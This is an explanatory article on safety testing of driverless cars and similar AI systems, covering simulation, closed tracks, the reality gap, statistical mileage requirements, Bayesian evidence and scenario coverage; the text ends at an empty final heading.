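# Testing safety-critical AI in realistic but safe environments: combining simulation with physical tests

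## Why neither real-world testing nor simulation is enough alone

Safety testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts in the world measures how likely the system is to cause harm, and under what conditions. Such systems drive cars, fly aircraft, help treat patients or operate live computer networks. Because they have to work among people, the most informative tests are often the ones in which a mistake would injure someone. Developers therefore divide the testing among computer simulation, laboratory benches, closed tracks and supervised ordinary use, then argue from the combined results that the system is safe enough.

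### A pedestrian who hesitates

When a driverless car turns right at a junction, a pedestrian at the side-street crossing may take a step, stop and look at the car. The car's software has to predict whether the person will cross or wait, then brake or proceed. Pedestrians commonly hesitate like this. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated pedestrian that reproduces ten documented crossing behaviours. In most runs, the simulated pedestrian paused or stepped back before crossing, and it did so more often in dense traffic, as real people do.

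The direct test would be to ask a volunteer to stand at the kerb and hesitate. But the test is worth running only if the car might make a mistake, and a mistake could mean hitting the volunteer. Finding a rare error also takes many repetitions, each of which puts the volunteer at risk again. Track engineers instead use dummies, which a car can hit without injuring anyone. *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, specifies articulated adult and child figures. But these figures follow a path that engineers set beforehand, so they can't reproduce what makes the situation hard, which is that a pedestrian watches the car and may change their mind.

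Waiting for the situation to arise in traffic is slow. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own comparison, its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance, or about one per 39 million miles, while average human drivers would have had an estimated 93, or about one per 3 million. At the human rate, a fleet of fifty test cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would have slightly less than one such crash a year, and only some of those crashes would involve a right turn past a hesitating pedestrian. Showing that a car is as safe overall as a human driver takes far more driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, adds that testing on the road exposes other road users to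 the failures that the testers are looking for.

Each event on the road also happens only once. In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo taxi approached. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the girl's father said the car stopped within 13 feet of her and nearly ran her over, while Waymo said it would not have hit her. Testers cannot rerun the same event on the road to see what the car would have done if she had fallen half a second later.

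A simulator can stage dangerous encounters with pedestrians as often as needed without hurting anyone, but someone has to program how the pedestrians behave. In CARLA, a driving simulator popular with researchers, the default pedestrian walks towards a set destination at up to a set speed and avoids nearby objects. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, point out that it has no model of how a person decides whether to cross. A car could pass thousands of runs against such pedestrians without encountering one who hesitates. Other researchers have trained simulated pedestrians to walk into cars, which exaggerates the danger. Wang and colleagues warn that a car tuned against either kind may be unsafe around real people, or so defensive that it keeps braking for no reason. When they put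 a more human-like pedestrian into the simulator, unsafe encounters occurred only with certain simulated individuals and under certain conditions, so a test with one typical pedestrian could easily have missed them.

### Representative and safe

A test environment is representative when it exposes the system to the conditions it would face in use. For the car at the crossing, these include inputs such as low sun, a wet lens and a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, as well as the behaviour of other people. Timing and hardware also matter, because a car at 30 km/h moves about 80 centimetres during a camera delay of a tenth of a second, and real brakes take time to act. The consequences should be realistic too, since a volunteer who knows that the car will stop may cross differently from someone who is unsure, and a car that brakes hard on an empty track has nobody close behind it.

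A test environment is safe when a failure cannot reach anyone, the possible damage has a known limit, and someone can stop the run. Meeting these conditions tends to remove what made the situation informative, which is the main trade-off in the field. A lower speed limits the damage but makes braking easier. A supervisor who stops the run protects everyone, but then no one learns whether the car would have recovered by itself. According to the University of Warwick's *Test Environment*, virtual environments offer scale and control, while the real world offers the exact conditions of use.

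A change that seems harmless can make a test less realistic than its designers expect. *2.7 Using simulation* (Ryan, Fetcher and Imai) describes tests of a golf cart that used a neural network to detect people and vehicles. In the laboratory, the cart ran on rollers, facing panels that stood in for a person or a car. Because the room was short, the team scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow and stop. The cart's vision sensors, which had been fairly accurate at the original distances, gave widely varying readings at the shorter ones. The team also tested the cart's software in a fully virtual environment. The simulated lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) ran too slowly at full detail, so the team kept only the 30 degrees straight ahead. Even on a powerful computer, the simulator completed only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and the lag built up. The delays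 also varied between runs, so the team could not repeat a test exactly or be sure that a changed result came from a change in the software.

A test environment only has to be realistic in the respects that matter for the purpose of the test, according to the University of York's *2.7 Using simulation*. A simulation that tests sensing needs detailed sensor data and an accurate model of effects such as weather, but not a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. A test of emergency braking would need realism in other respects.

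### Systems, scenarios and environments

The system under test is the AI system whose safety the testers are assessing, together with its software and hardware. For a driverless car, this usually means the sensors, driving software, on-board computers, steering and brakes.

An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The term has legal force in Europe, where the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples. The ODD doesn't specify how often each situation occurs. The operational profile does this with a probability distribution over the situations that occur in actual use. Two cities can lie within the same ODD but have different profiles,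 for example if pedestrians step out at every second junction in one and once a week in the other. A weakness in handling these pedestrians that hardly matters in the second city could be serious in the first.

A scenario describes how a situation develops over time, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing while a car approaches. This example leaves many details open. A scenario becomes concrete when every parameter has a value. In one set-up that Wang and colleagues used, the pedestrian stands 2 metres from the kerb and 4 metres from the centre line of the car's lane, and the car is 6 seconds away, approaching on a straight road at 30 km/h. Changing the 6 seconds to 10 gives another concrete scenario.

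In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car edges forward, the pedestrian may step back, and the next camera image shows this. Playing recorded video to the driving software is an open-loop test, because the video stays the same whatever the software does. This can show whether the software recognises the pedestrian, but not how the encounter would have ended with the software driving.

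The main environments differ in how much of the test is physical.

| Environment | What is real | What is simulated or staged | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | Nothing physical | Vehicle, sensors, road and traffic, sometimes the driving logic too | Nobody |
| Software-in-the-loop (a fully virtual test with the real software) | The driving software | Everything around it | Nobody |
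| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and some electronics, such as the control computer | The signals that reach the electronics, and the world behind them | Laboratory staff, slightly |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle | Part or all of its surroundings | Staff near the vehicle |
| Closed track | Vehicle, sensors, road surface, weather | Other road users, often dummies | Staff on the track |
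| Supervised public use | Everything | Nothing, though a person stands ready to intervene | Passengers and the public |

In a mixed-reality test, which is close to vehicle-in-the-loop, a real vehicle on a real track reacts to virtual road users that engineers feed into its software or sensors. Researchers use these labels loosely, and Ryan and colleagues class the golf cart on its rollers as hardware-in-the-loop, although the whole vehicle took part. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers state what was simulated and what was real separately for the road, the other road users, the sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its motion and its control computer.

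### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. It can cause false confidence, when a system passes a simulated test but would fail in reality, or a false alarm, when the simulation produces a failure that would not occur in reality.

Both errors appeared in one experiment with a small car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built indoor tracks, copied them into a simulator and compared runs of the same scenario in simulation and on the physical track. They tested a modular system, which grouped lidar readings to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them, and a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. In the harder layout, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after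 it. A second room, which the network had never seen in training, had a different floor, narrower lane markings and a more cluttered background. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and setting | Failures in reality | Failures in software-in-the-loop | Failures in mixed reality | Software-in-the-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | False confidence |
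| Neural network, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | False alarm |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | False confidence |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | None |

On the same track, the same simulator overestimated one system's performance and underestimated the other's, so a simulator that is accurate for one system may not be accurate for another. The researchers traced the modular car's failures to its lidar by giving the planner the obstacles' true positions instead of the lidar's estimates. The real car then completed all eight runs, as did the simulated one. The simulated lidar readings had been too clean to cause the errors that the real readings caused.

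The mixed-reality column suggests that the trade-off between representativeness and safety can be partly avoided. The car moved physically and used its real sensors, the researchers blended virtual elements into the sensor data, and the failure counts matched the real-world counts in every row. However, the counts are small and come from a toy-sized car indoors, so they do not establish that the same holds for a full-size car in traffic.

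False confidence is the more dangerous error because nothing prompts anyone to look for it. After a false alarm, engineers investigate the failure, perhaps repeat the run on a track, and find that the simulator was wrong. They lose time and money, and may reject a sound design or make the car too cautious. After a false pass, they move on to the next test, and the failure stays in the car until it appears on a track or, at worst, on a public road. The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests that stricter pass marks may be appropriate where false confidence has worse consequences than a false alarm, provided that testers also report the extra false alarms that result.

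### Why learned components make the gap matter more

Engineers simulated control software long before cars contained neural networks, and their simulators were imperfect too. But a conventionally programmed adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other traffic, uses rules written by engineers and a few measurements, such as the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Engineers can tell from these rules which quantities the simulator has to get right, and calculate how much a half-metre error in the distance would change the braking.

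A learned component gets its behaviour from training examples. If it takes in whole camera images, nobody has written down which image features it relies on, so nobody can list the features a simulator must reproduce. A simulated street that looks convincing to a person is weak evidence that the simulator reproduces them. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in the 2026 survey that real and synthetic inputs can look alike yet produce different internal representations and responses in a network. The small car in the unfamiliar room is probably an example. Its network failed all three real runs and passed all three simulated ones, and the researchers' likely explanation is that the simulator's unchanging visuals did not show how different the new room looked. The modular car, which found obstacles by lidar and contained no such network, drove safely in that room in every environment.

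Hand-written software can also fail, as the modular car did four times in the harder layout. Its engineers could find the cause by inserting correct values between the sensing and planning stages. A network that turns images directly into driving commands has no such boundary where they could do this. Retraining can also change which details of the input matter, so a comparison between simulator and reality that held for the previous version may not hold for the new one.

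Regulators now ask for several kinds of evidence together. New United Nations rules require manufacturers of automated driving systems to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and to show that their virtual tools are credible (UN News, 2026). The manufacturer combines the results in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft rules, notes that they emphasise this kind of argument over a single numerical pass mark.

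## Stating the safety claim and calculating how much testing it needs

A safety case needs a claim that test results could contradict, so the claim has to specify the harm, the unit of exposure, the benchmark and the required confidence. For example, the claim could be that, with 95% confidence, the car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate on US roads in 2013. "The car is safe" is too vague, because no particular crash would refute it. The choice of harm affects the amount of testing most, because testing a claim about crashes can take less than a hundredth of the driving required for a claim about deaths.

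### Harm, benchmark and unit

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, puts the 2013 US rates at 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. These rates depend on the year and on which vehicles are counted. The death rate was 1.73 in 1994. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, and was 1.34 in 2022. The figures also include motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate, so comparing a driverless car only with other cars sets a stricter benchmark. Official counts of injuries and crashes are too low because some go unreported.

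The unit can be a mile, an hour, a trip or a scenario. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) distinguish separate trials, such as trips, from continuous exposure, such as miles driven. Trials have a probability of failure, while exposure has a failure rate. They advise choosing a unit that fits how testers collect the data.

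For scenarios, they define the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario, which they write as θ:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx, over all x in D

Here D is the set of all concrete scenarios within the operational design domain, and x is one of them. I(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, or how likely x is in actual use. The integral adds up the probability of every scenario in which the system fails, so θ is the chance of failure in a scenario drawn at random from actual use. "Failure" can mean a death, a crash or a near miss, depending on the claim.

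If testers sort the scenarios into groups, θ is the sum of each group's failure probability multiplied by its share of actual use. Suppose a car fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a hesitating pedestrian and in 1 of every million other scenarios. The same car would have a θ of about 11 in a million in a city where such pedestrians make up 1% of scenarios, and about 1.1 in a million where they make up 0.01%.

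Coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that the tests included, cannot replace θ because it doesn't account for how often each situation occurs. The number of faults fixed cannot replace it either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of such faults might hardly reduce the residual risk, the probability of harm that remains after testing and repair.

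### The zero-failure rule

The simplest calculation assumes that the system never fails during the test. If each trial has a probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − p and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 scenarios without a failure, for example, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 1%. This means that a system that failed more than 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300, not that there is a 95% probability that the tested system's failure rate is below 1%.

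Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles shows that the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in about six weeks, but a fleet of that size would amount to widespread deployment. Waymo had driven nearly as far by mid-2026, but in public service, after the decision to release its cars.

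Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the required distance. Using the 2022 death rate as the benchmark reduces the distance to about 224 million miles. It rises to about 420 million at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. If one person dies during the test, the distance rises to about 435 million miles, because the calculation for one failure replaces the zero-failure rule.

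Stating the claim per scenario instead of per mile does not reduce the driving required. If a car meets two scenarios per mile, the allowed death rate per scenario is half the rate per mile, so supporting the same claim takes 550 million scenarios, which is still 275 million miles.

### Showing that the car is better than a human driver

A zero-failure test would reject most cars that are slightly safer than human drivers. A car with a death rate 20% below the human rate would cause an average of 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have about a 9% chance of causing none. To show an improvement of this size, testers have to use a test that allows some deaths, and count enough of them to distinguish the car's death rate from the human rate.

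Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, the car would cause an average of 43 deaths, compared with 54 at the human rate. But a count that averages 43 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the difference of 11 is barely large enough for 95% confidence. Even then, the car would pass only half the time, because half of all counts would be above the average. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

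Smaller improvements are much harder to show. Random variation grows only with the square root of the number of deaths, so halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the distance needed. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred-car fleet. These figures treat the human death rate as known exactly, and allowing for uncertainty about it would add more miles.

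### The same limit in aviation software

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for life-critical equipment. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

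Some engineers hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which extrapolate a program's reliability from its improvement as programmers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the required level. But rarer faults take longer to appear, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

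In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their 1993 paper, which had argued that even testing, sound engineering practice and redundant design combined would often fall several orders of magnitude short of the required assurance. Someone who knows only that a program has run for a thousand hours without failing can give no better than even odds that it will run for another thousand. The limit on achievable assurance depends on the system and on the evidence that testers can feasibly collect. Littlewood and Strigini therefore reject other writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

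They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. For driverless cars, the reality gap adds another doubt, because millions of simulated scenarios without a failure would put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator.

Aircraft certification offers a partial way around the limit. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that the initial evidence for a new aircraft type has to cover only the first six months or so of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than its whole service life. Experience from that period then supports a claim about the next period.

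### Using earlier evidence without optimistic assumptions

A Bayesian calculation can include what developers learned before the road test, which the zero-failure rule leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. People often mistakenly think the zero-failure rule gives that probability.

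When a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify a complete distribution over failure rates as low as one in a hundred million. If they choose a convenient curve, they add assumptions that nobody has defended and that may be too optimistic.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can support, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. This confidence might come from a simple, separately verified backup system that can stop the car when the learned software makes a mistake. The aim is to become 95% confident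 that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

In the least favourable prior, the car has a 90% chance of being exactly 100 times safer than a human driver and a 10% chance of being only just worse than one. A far more dangerous car would probably cause a death early in the test, but one that is slightly too dangerous is hard to distinguish from a good one. The table shows what happens after 69 million miles without a death.

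| Possible car | Probability before the test | Chance of no deaths in 69 million miles | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than a human driver | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Just worse than a human driver | 10% | 47% | 5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled so that its entries add up to 100%. The assessor reaches 95% confidence after a quarter of the distance that the zero-failure rule requires. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence instead of 90% would need 476 million miles to reach 95%.

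The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated, so the shorter test is justified only if the initial 90% has a good basis. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the original goal of 100 times safer, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

A death during testing greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose the claim is now a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, and one person has died. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely would require 1.15 billion miles in total, but the conservative calculation requires 3.9 billion. This calculation uses the least favourable assumption, which is now that the 90% belief referred to an almost perfect car. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the belief that had made a short test sufficient.

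### Independent trials and a constant failure rate

All these calculations assume independent, or nearly independent, trials. A thousand runs in which a pedestrian's starting point varies by a few millimetres are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If results came in identical groups of ten, 300 passes would amount to only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1%.

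Failures in real driving can also cluster, for example when a car misreads the same wet junction every time it passes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure immediately follows another failure.

The level of detail in the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records of a safety monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out its planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The paper finds that if the failure counts don't separate these two kinds, even an assessor who tries to use the records cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

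The failure rate also has to stay constant, which requires a stable operational profile. In the two-city example, a failure-free record in the city with few hesitating pedestrians would be weak evidence about the other city, where θ is ten times as high. A summer test is similarly weak evidence about winter. Zhao and colleagues (2020) accept a constant rate as a reasonable approximation in many practical cases, but warn that a steady accident rate in the past is not enough to justify the assumption.

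### After a software update

Test miles driven before an update were driven by a different system. Simon Burton, then a safety director at Bosch, writes in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that testers would have to start again whenever the driving function or its environment changes. He uses German crash statistics to get an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions, and showing that a system matches this average would require 11.6 million collision-free kilometres each time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires test results supporting a reliability claim to come from the same software version.

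This rule is strict, since many updates change little. Developers can carry over some of the old version's evidence if they have good reason to believe the new version is no worse. In the example from the 2020 paper, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain the new version is no worse needs no further driving to make the same claim about it. One who is 99% confident needs about 19 million more death-free miles, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

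The last figure is more than the old version needed in total, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers, but is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. More miles on the old version cannot remove the remaining doubt, because those miles give no information about what the update changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same approach to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change.

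Engineers will find it hard to justify 99% confidence in an update to learned software, because retraining can alter a network's behaviour in situations they did not intend to change. They need to test the new version extensively before they can rely on the old version's record.

### Counting less severe events

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so claims about them need far less driving. Kalra and Paddock's figures show how large the difference is:

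| Event | US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Large improvements take fewer miles to detect. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo's cars, after 7.1 million miles, had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury than human drivers.

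Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued for counting crashes instead of deaths because seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and will still do so when no human is driving. This supports a link between crashes and deaths but does not establish that the ratio of deaths to crashes would stay the same with driverless cars. The 2013 figures show one death for about every 174 reported crashes. A driverless car that crashed half as often as human drivers, but whose crashes were three times as likely to kill, would cause 50% more deaths.

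The ratio could well change, because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. In a later comparison over 56.7 million miles, also cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Kinds of crash that fall less make up a larger share of those that remain, and they may be more or less deadly than the average crash among human drivers. Developers who use crash counts to support a claim about deaths therefore need evidence of how severe the remaining crashes are, such as impact speeds and who was hit.

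Near misses are more common still. Burton suggests using them with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any yet observed. Testers could record the smallest gap between the car and each pedestrian, then estimate how often the gap would shrink to zero. He notes that such estimates rest on assumptions that need other evidence to support them. One is that collisions develop the same way as near misses. A tendency to brake late will show up in the record as a series of narrow gaps, but a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all may hit someone without any earlier near misses.

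## Choosing test scenarios and measuring what they cover

Developers who test with scenarios have to decide which ones to run and when they have run enough. Coverage percentages help with both decisions, but even 100% coverage does not show how likely the car is to cause harm.

### Four levels of description

Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the functional, logical and concrete levels because safety experts discuss hazards in ordinary language, while test equipment needs exact numbers. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers later added an abstract level between functional and logical. The table applies all four to the hesitating pedestrian.

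| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | A car turns right. A pedestrian at the side-street crossing steps forward, stops, then crosses or waits. |
| Abstract | Machine-readable rules about who does what, and in what order | The pedestrian enters the road before the car reaches the crossing, and stands still while the car approaches. |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges, sometimes with probabilities | Car speed 10 to 30 km/h, pause 0 to 3 seconds, walking speed 0.8 to 1.8 metres per second |
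| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 20 km/h, 1.2 seconds, 1.4 metres per second |

Even a concrete scenario may not fully determine what happens in a test. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish the starting conditions that testers set before a run from the full sequence of events, which exists only afterwards. In a closed-loop test, the same starting conditions lead to one sequence if the car brakes early and another if it edges forward. A list of the scenarios that testers set up therefore does not fully describe the situations the car faced.

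### Ten billion versions of one crossing

Engineers writing a logical scenario have to decide which parameters matter. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that sorts parameters into five layers: road layout, signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, road users and their movements, and weather and light. For the crossing, the model could produce ten parameters: corner radius, lane width, signal timing, the position of a roadworks barrier, the car's speed, the pedestrian's starting point, walking speed and length of pause, rain, and light.

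Ten parameters with ten values each give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, concrete scenarios. At one minute per run, a single simulator would need about 19,000 years to test them all, and a thousand simulators would need 19 years. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) concludes that exhaustive testing is infeasible and stresses that everyone with a stake in the result must accept the coverage criterion used instead.

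One such criterion is pairwise testing, in which every pair of values has to occur together in at least one test. Three parameters with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair:

| Test | Weather | Light | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Rain | Night | No |

Pairwise testing saves more tests as the number of parameters grows. The ten parameters at the crossing have 4,500 pairs of values, and each test contains 45 pairs, so pairwise testing needs at least 100 tests. A standard construction covers every pair in 121. Testers first have to exclude impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road, which the scenario generator in *ComOpT* (2021) excludes.

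Pairwise testing is not guaranteed to find failures that occur only when three or more conditions combine. For example, a car would pass all four tests in the table even if it failed to detect the pedestrian behind a van on a rainy night.

Research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that such failures are uncommon in conventional software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters cause most failures, and nearly all involve six at most. In a NASA database application, one or two parameter values were enough to trigger 93% of failures. NIST still considers pairwise testing insufficient, and suggests covering all combinations of four to six parameters. With ten values per parameter, this takes at least 10,000 tests for combinations of four parameters and a million for six.

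The six-parameter limit may not hold for learned components. A network that processes camera images may respond to a combination of many details that nobody has listed as parameters. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), which uses combinations of parameters in driving tests, warns that a fault may depend on more parameters than the tests combine.

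### Where scenarios come from

Developers usually draw on several sources, because each tends to miss something.

| Source | What it contributes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Dangers that follow from how the car could malfunction, even if nobody has seen them yet | Whatever the analysts do not think of |
| Crash reports | Situations that have injured people | Crashes that drivers narrowly avoided, and mistakes that only a driverless car would make |
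| Recorded driving | Real behaviour, with realistic timing and frequency | Rare events, and anything the sensors did not pick up |
| Expert lists | Cases that experienced testers know to be difficult | Unfamiliar combinations and local habits |
| Traffic rules | What the law requires of the car | Rule-breaking, and lawful but ambiguous behaviour such as hesitation |
| Automatic generation | Large numbers of variations | Realism, since software may combine values that never occur together |

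A crash report may record that a car hit someone on a crossing but omit that the person had stepped back a second earlier. Driving recordings would show the step, but might contain few cases in which it led to danger. Engineers can take the movement from the recordings and automatically vary its timing to make the encounter more dangerous.

Generated variations need checking for realism. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that work on automated driving. One said that critical scenarios from optimisation software or AI could be unlike actual driving. Another said it is hard to judge how realistic simulated images and lidar data are.

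European projects are linking separate scenario databases so that developers can search them all for scenarios that match an ODD, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). One database can then fill gaps in another, but not gaps that they all share, which could arise if few of the recordings come from streets with many pedestrians.

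### The case for scenario-based testing

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo engineers Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe tests in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. The scenarios come from crashes and near crashes involving human drivers, Waymo's own test driving and expert knowledge.

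If another driver ran a red light in front of a self-driving car once every million miles, the car would have to drive a billion miles to encounter a thousand variations of that event. In simulation, engineers can run all thousand before the software drives anyone. They can also repeat them for each new version, which matters because an update weakens the evidence from earlier driving. Waymo aims to finish the evaluation within several weeks of selecting a software version.

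Scenario tests can also set a demanding standard. Waymo compares its car with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, which no real driver manages all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who was responding to someone else's action. Waymo groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and requires its car to do at least as well as the model within these groups. Good results with other cars therefore cannot offset poor results with cyclists, as they could in an overall crash rate.

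Kusano and colleagues do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur or claim to estimate a crash rate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also presents scenario testing as one method among several.

### What a coverage percentage measures

A coverage percentage is the share of a list that the tests have covered. The list may contain elements of the ODD, such as rain or zebra crossings, or combinations of parameter values. It may also contain safety requirements, such as giving way to pedestrians, or system behaviours, such as braking, swerving and waiting. Behaviours are hard to list completely for learned software because nobody wrote them into the program.

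For ODD elements, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose this formula:

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over every tag L, such as "night", and every scenario category C, such as "pedestrian crosses". N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number developers want for each combination. Suppose they want ten crossings by day and ten by night, and have 200 by day and 4 by night. The daytime crossings count as only ten, so coverage is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

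De Gelder and colleagues applied the formula to more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways, using ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% when they required ten scenarios for every pairing of tag and category. But none of the ten categories applied at about a quarter of the recorded moments. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have closed this gap. The recordings covered only cars and trucks, so the 100% coverage did not include pedestrians.

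### Why full coverage does not give the residual risk

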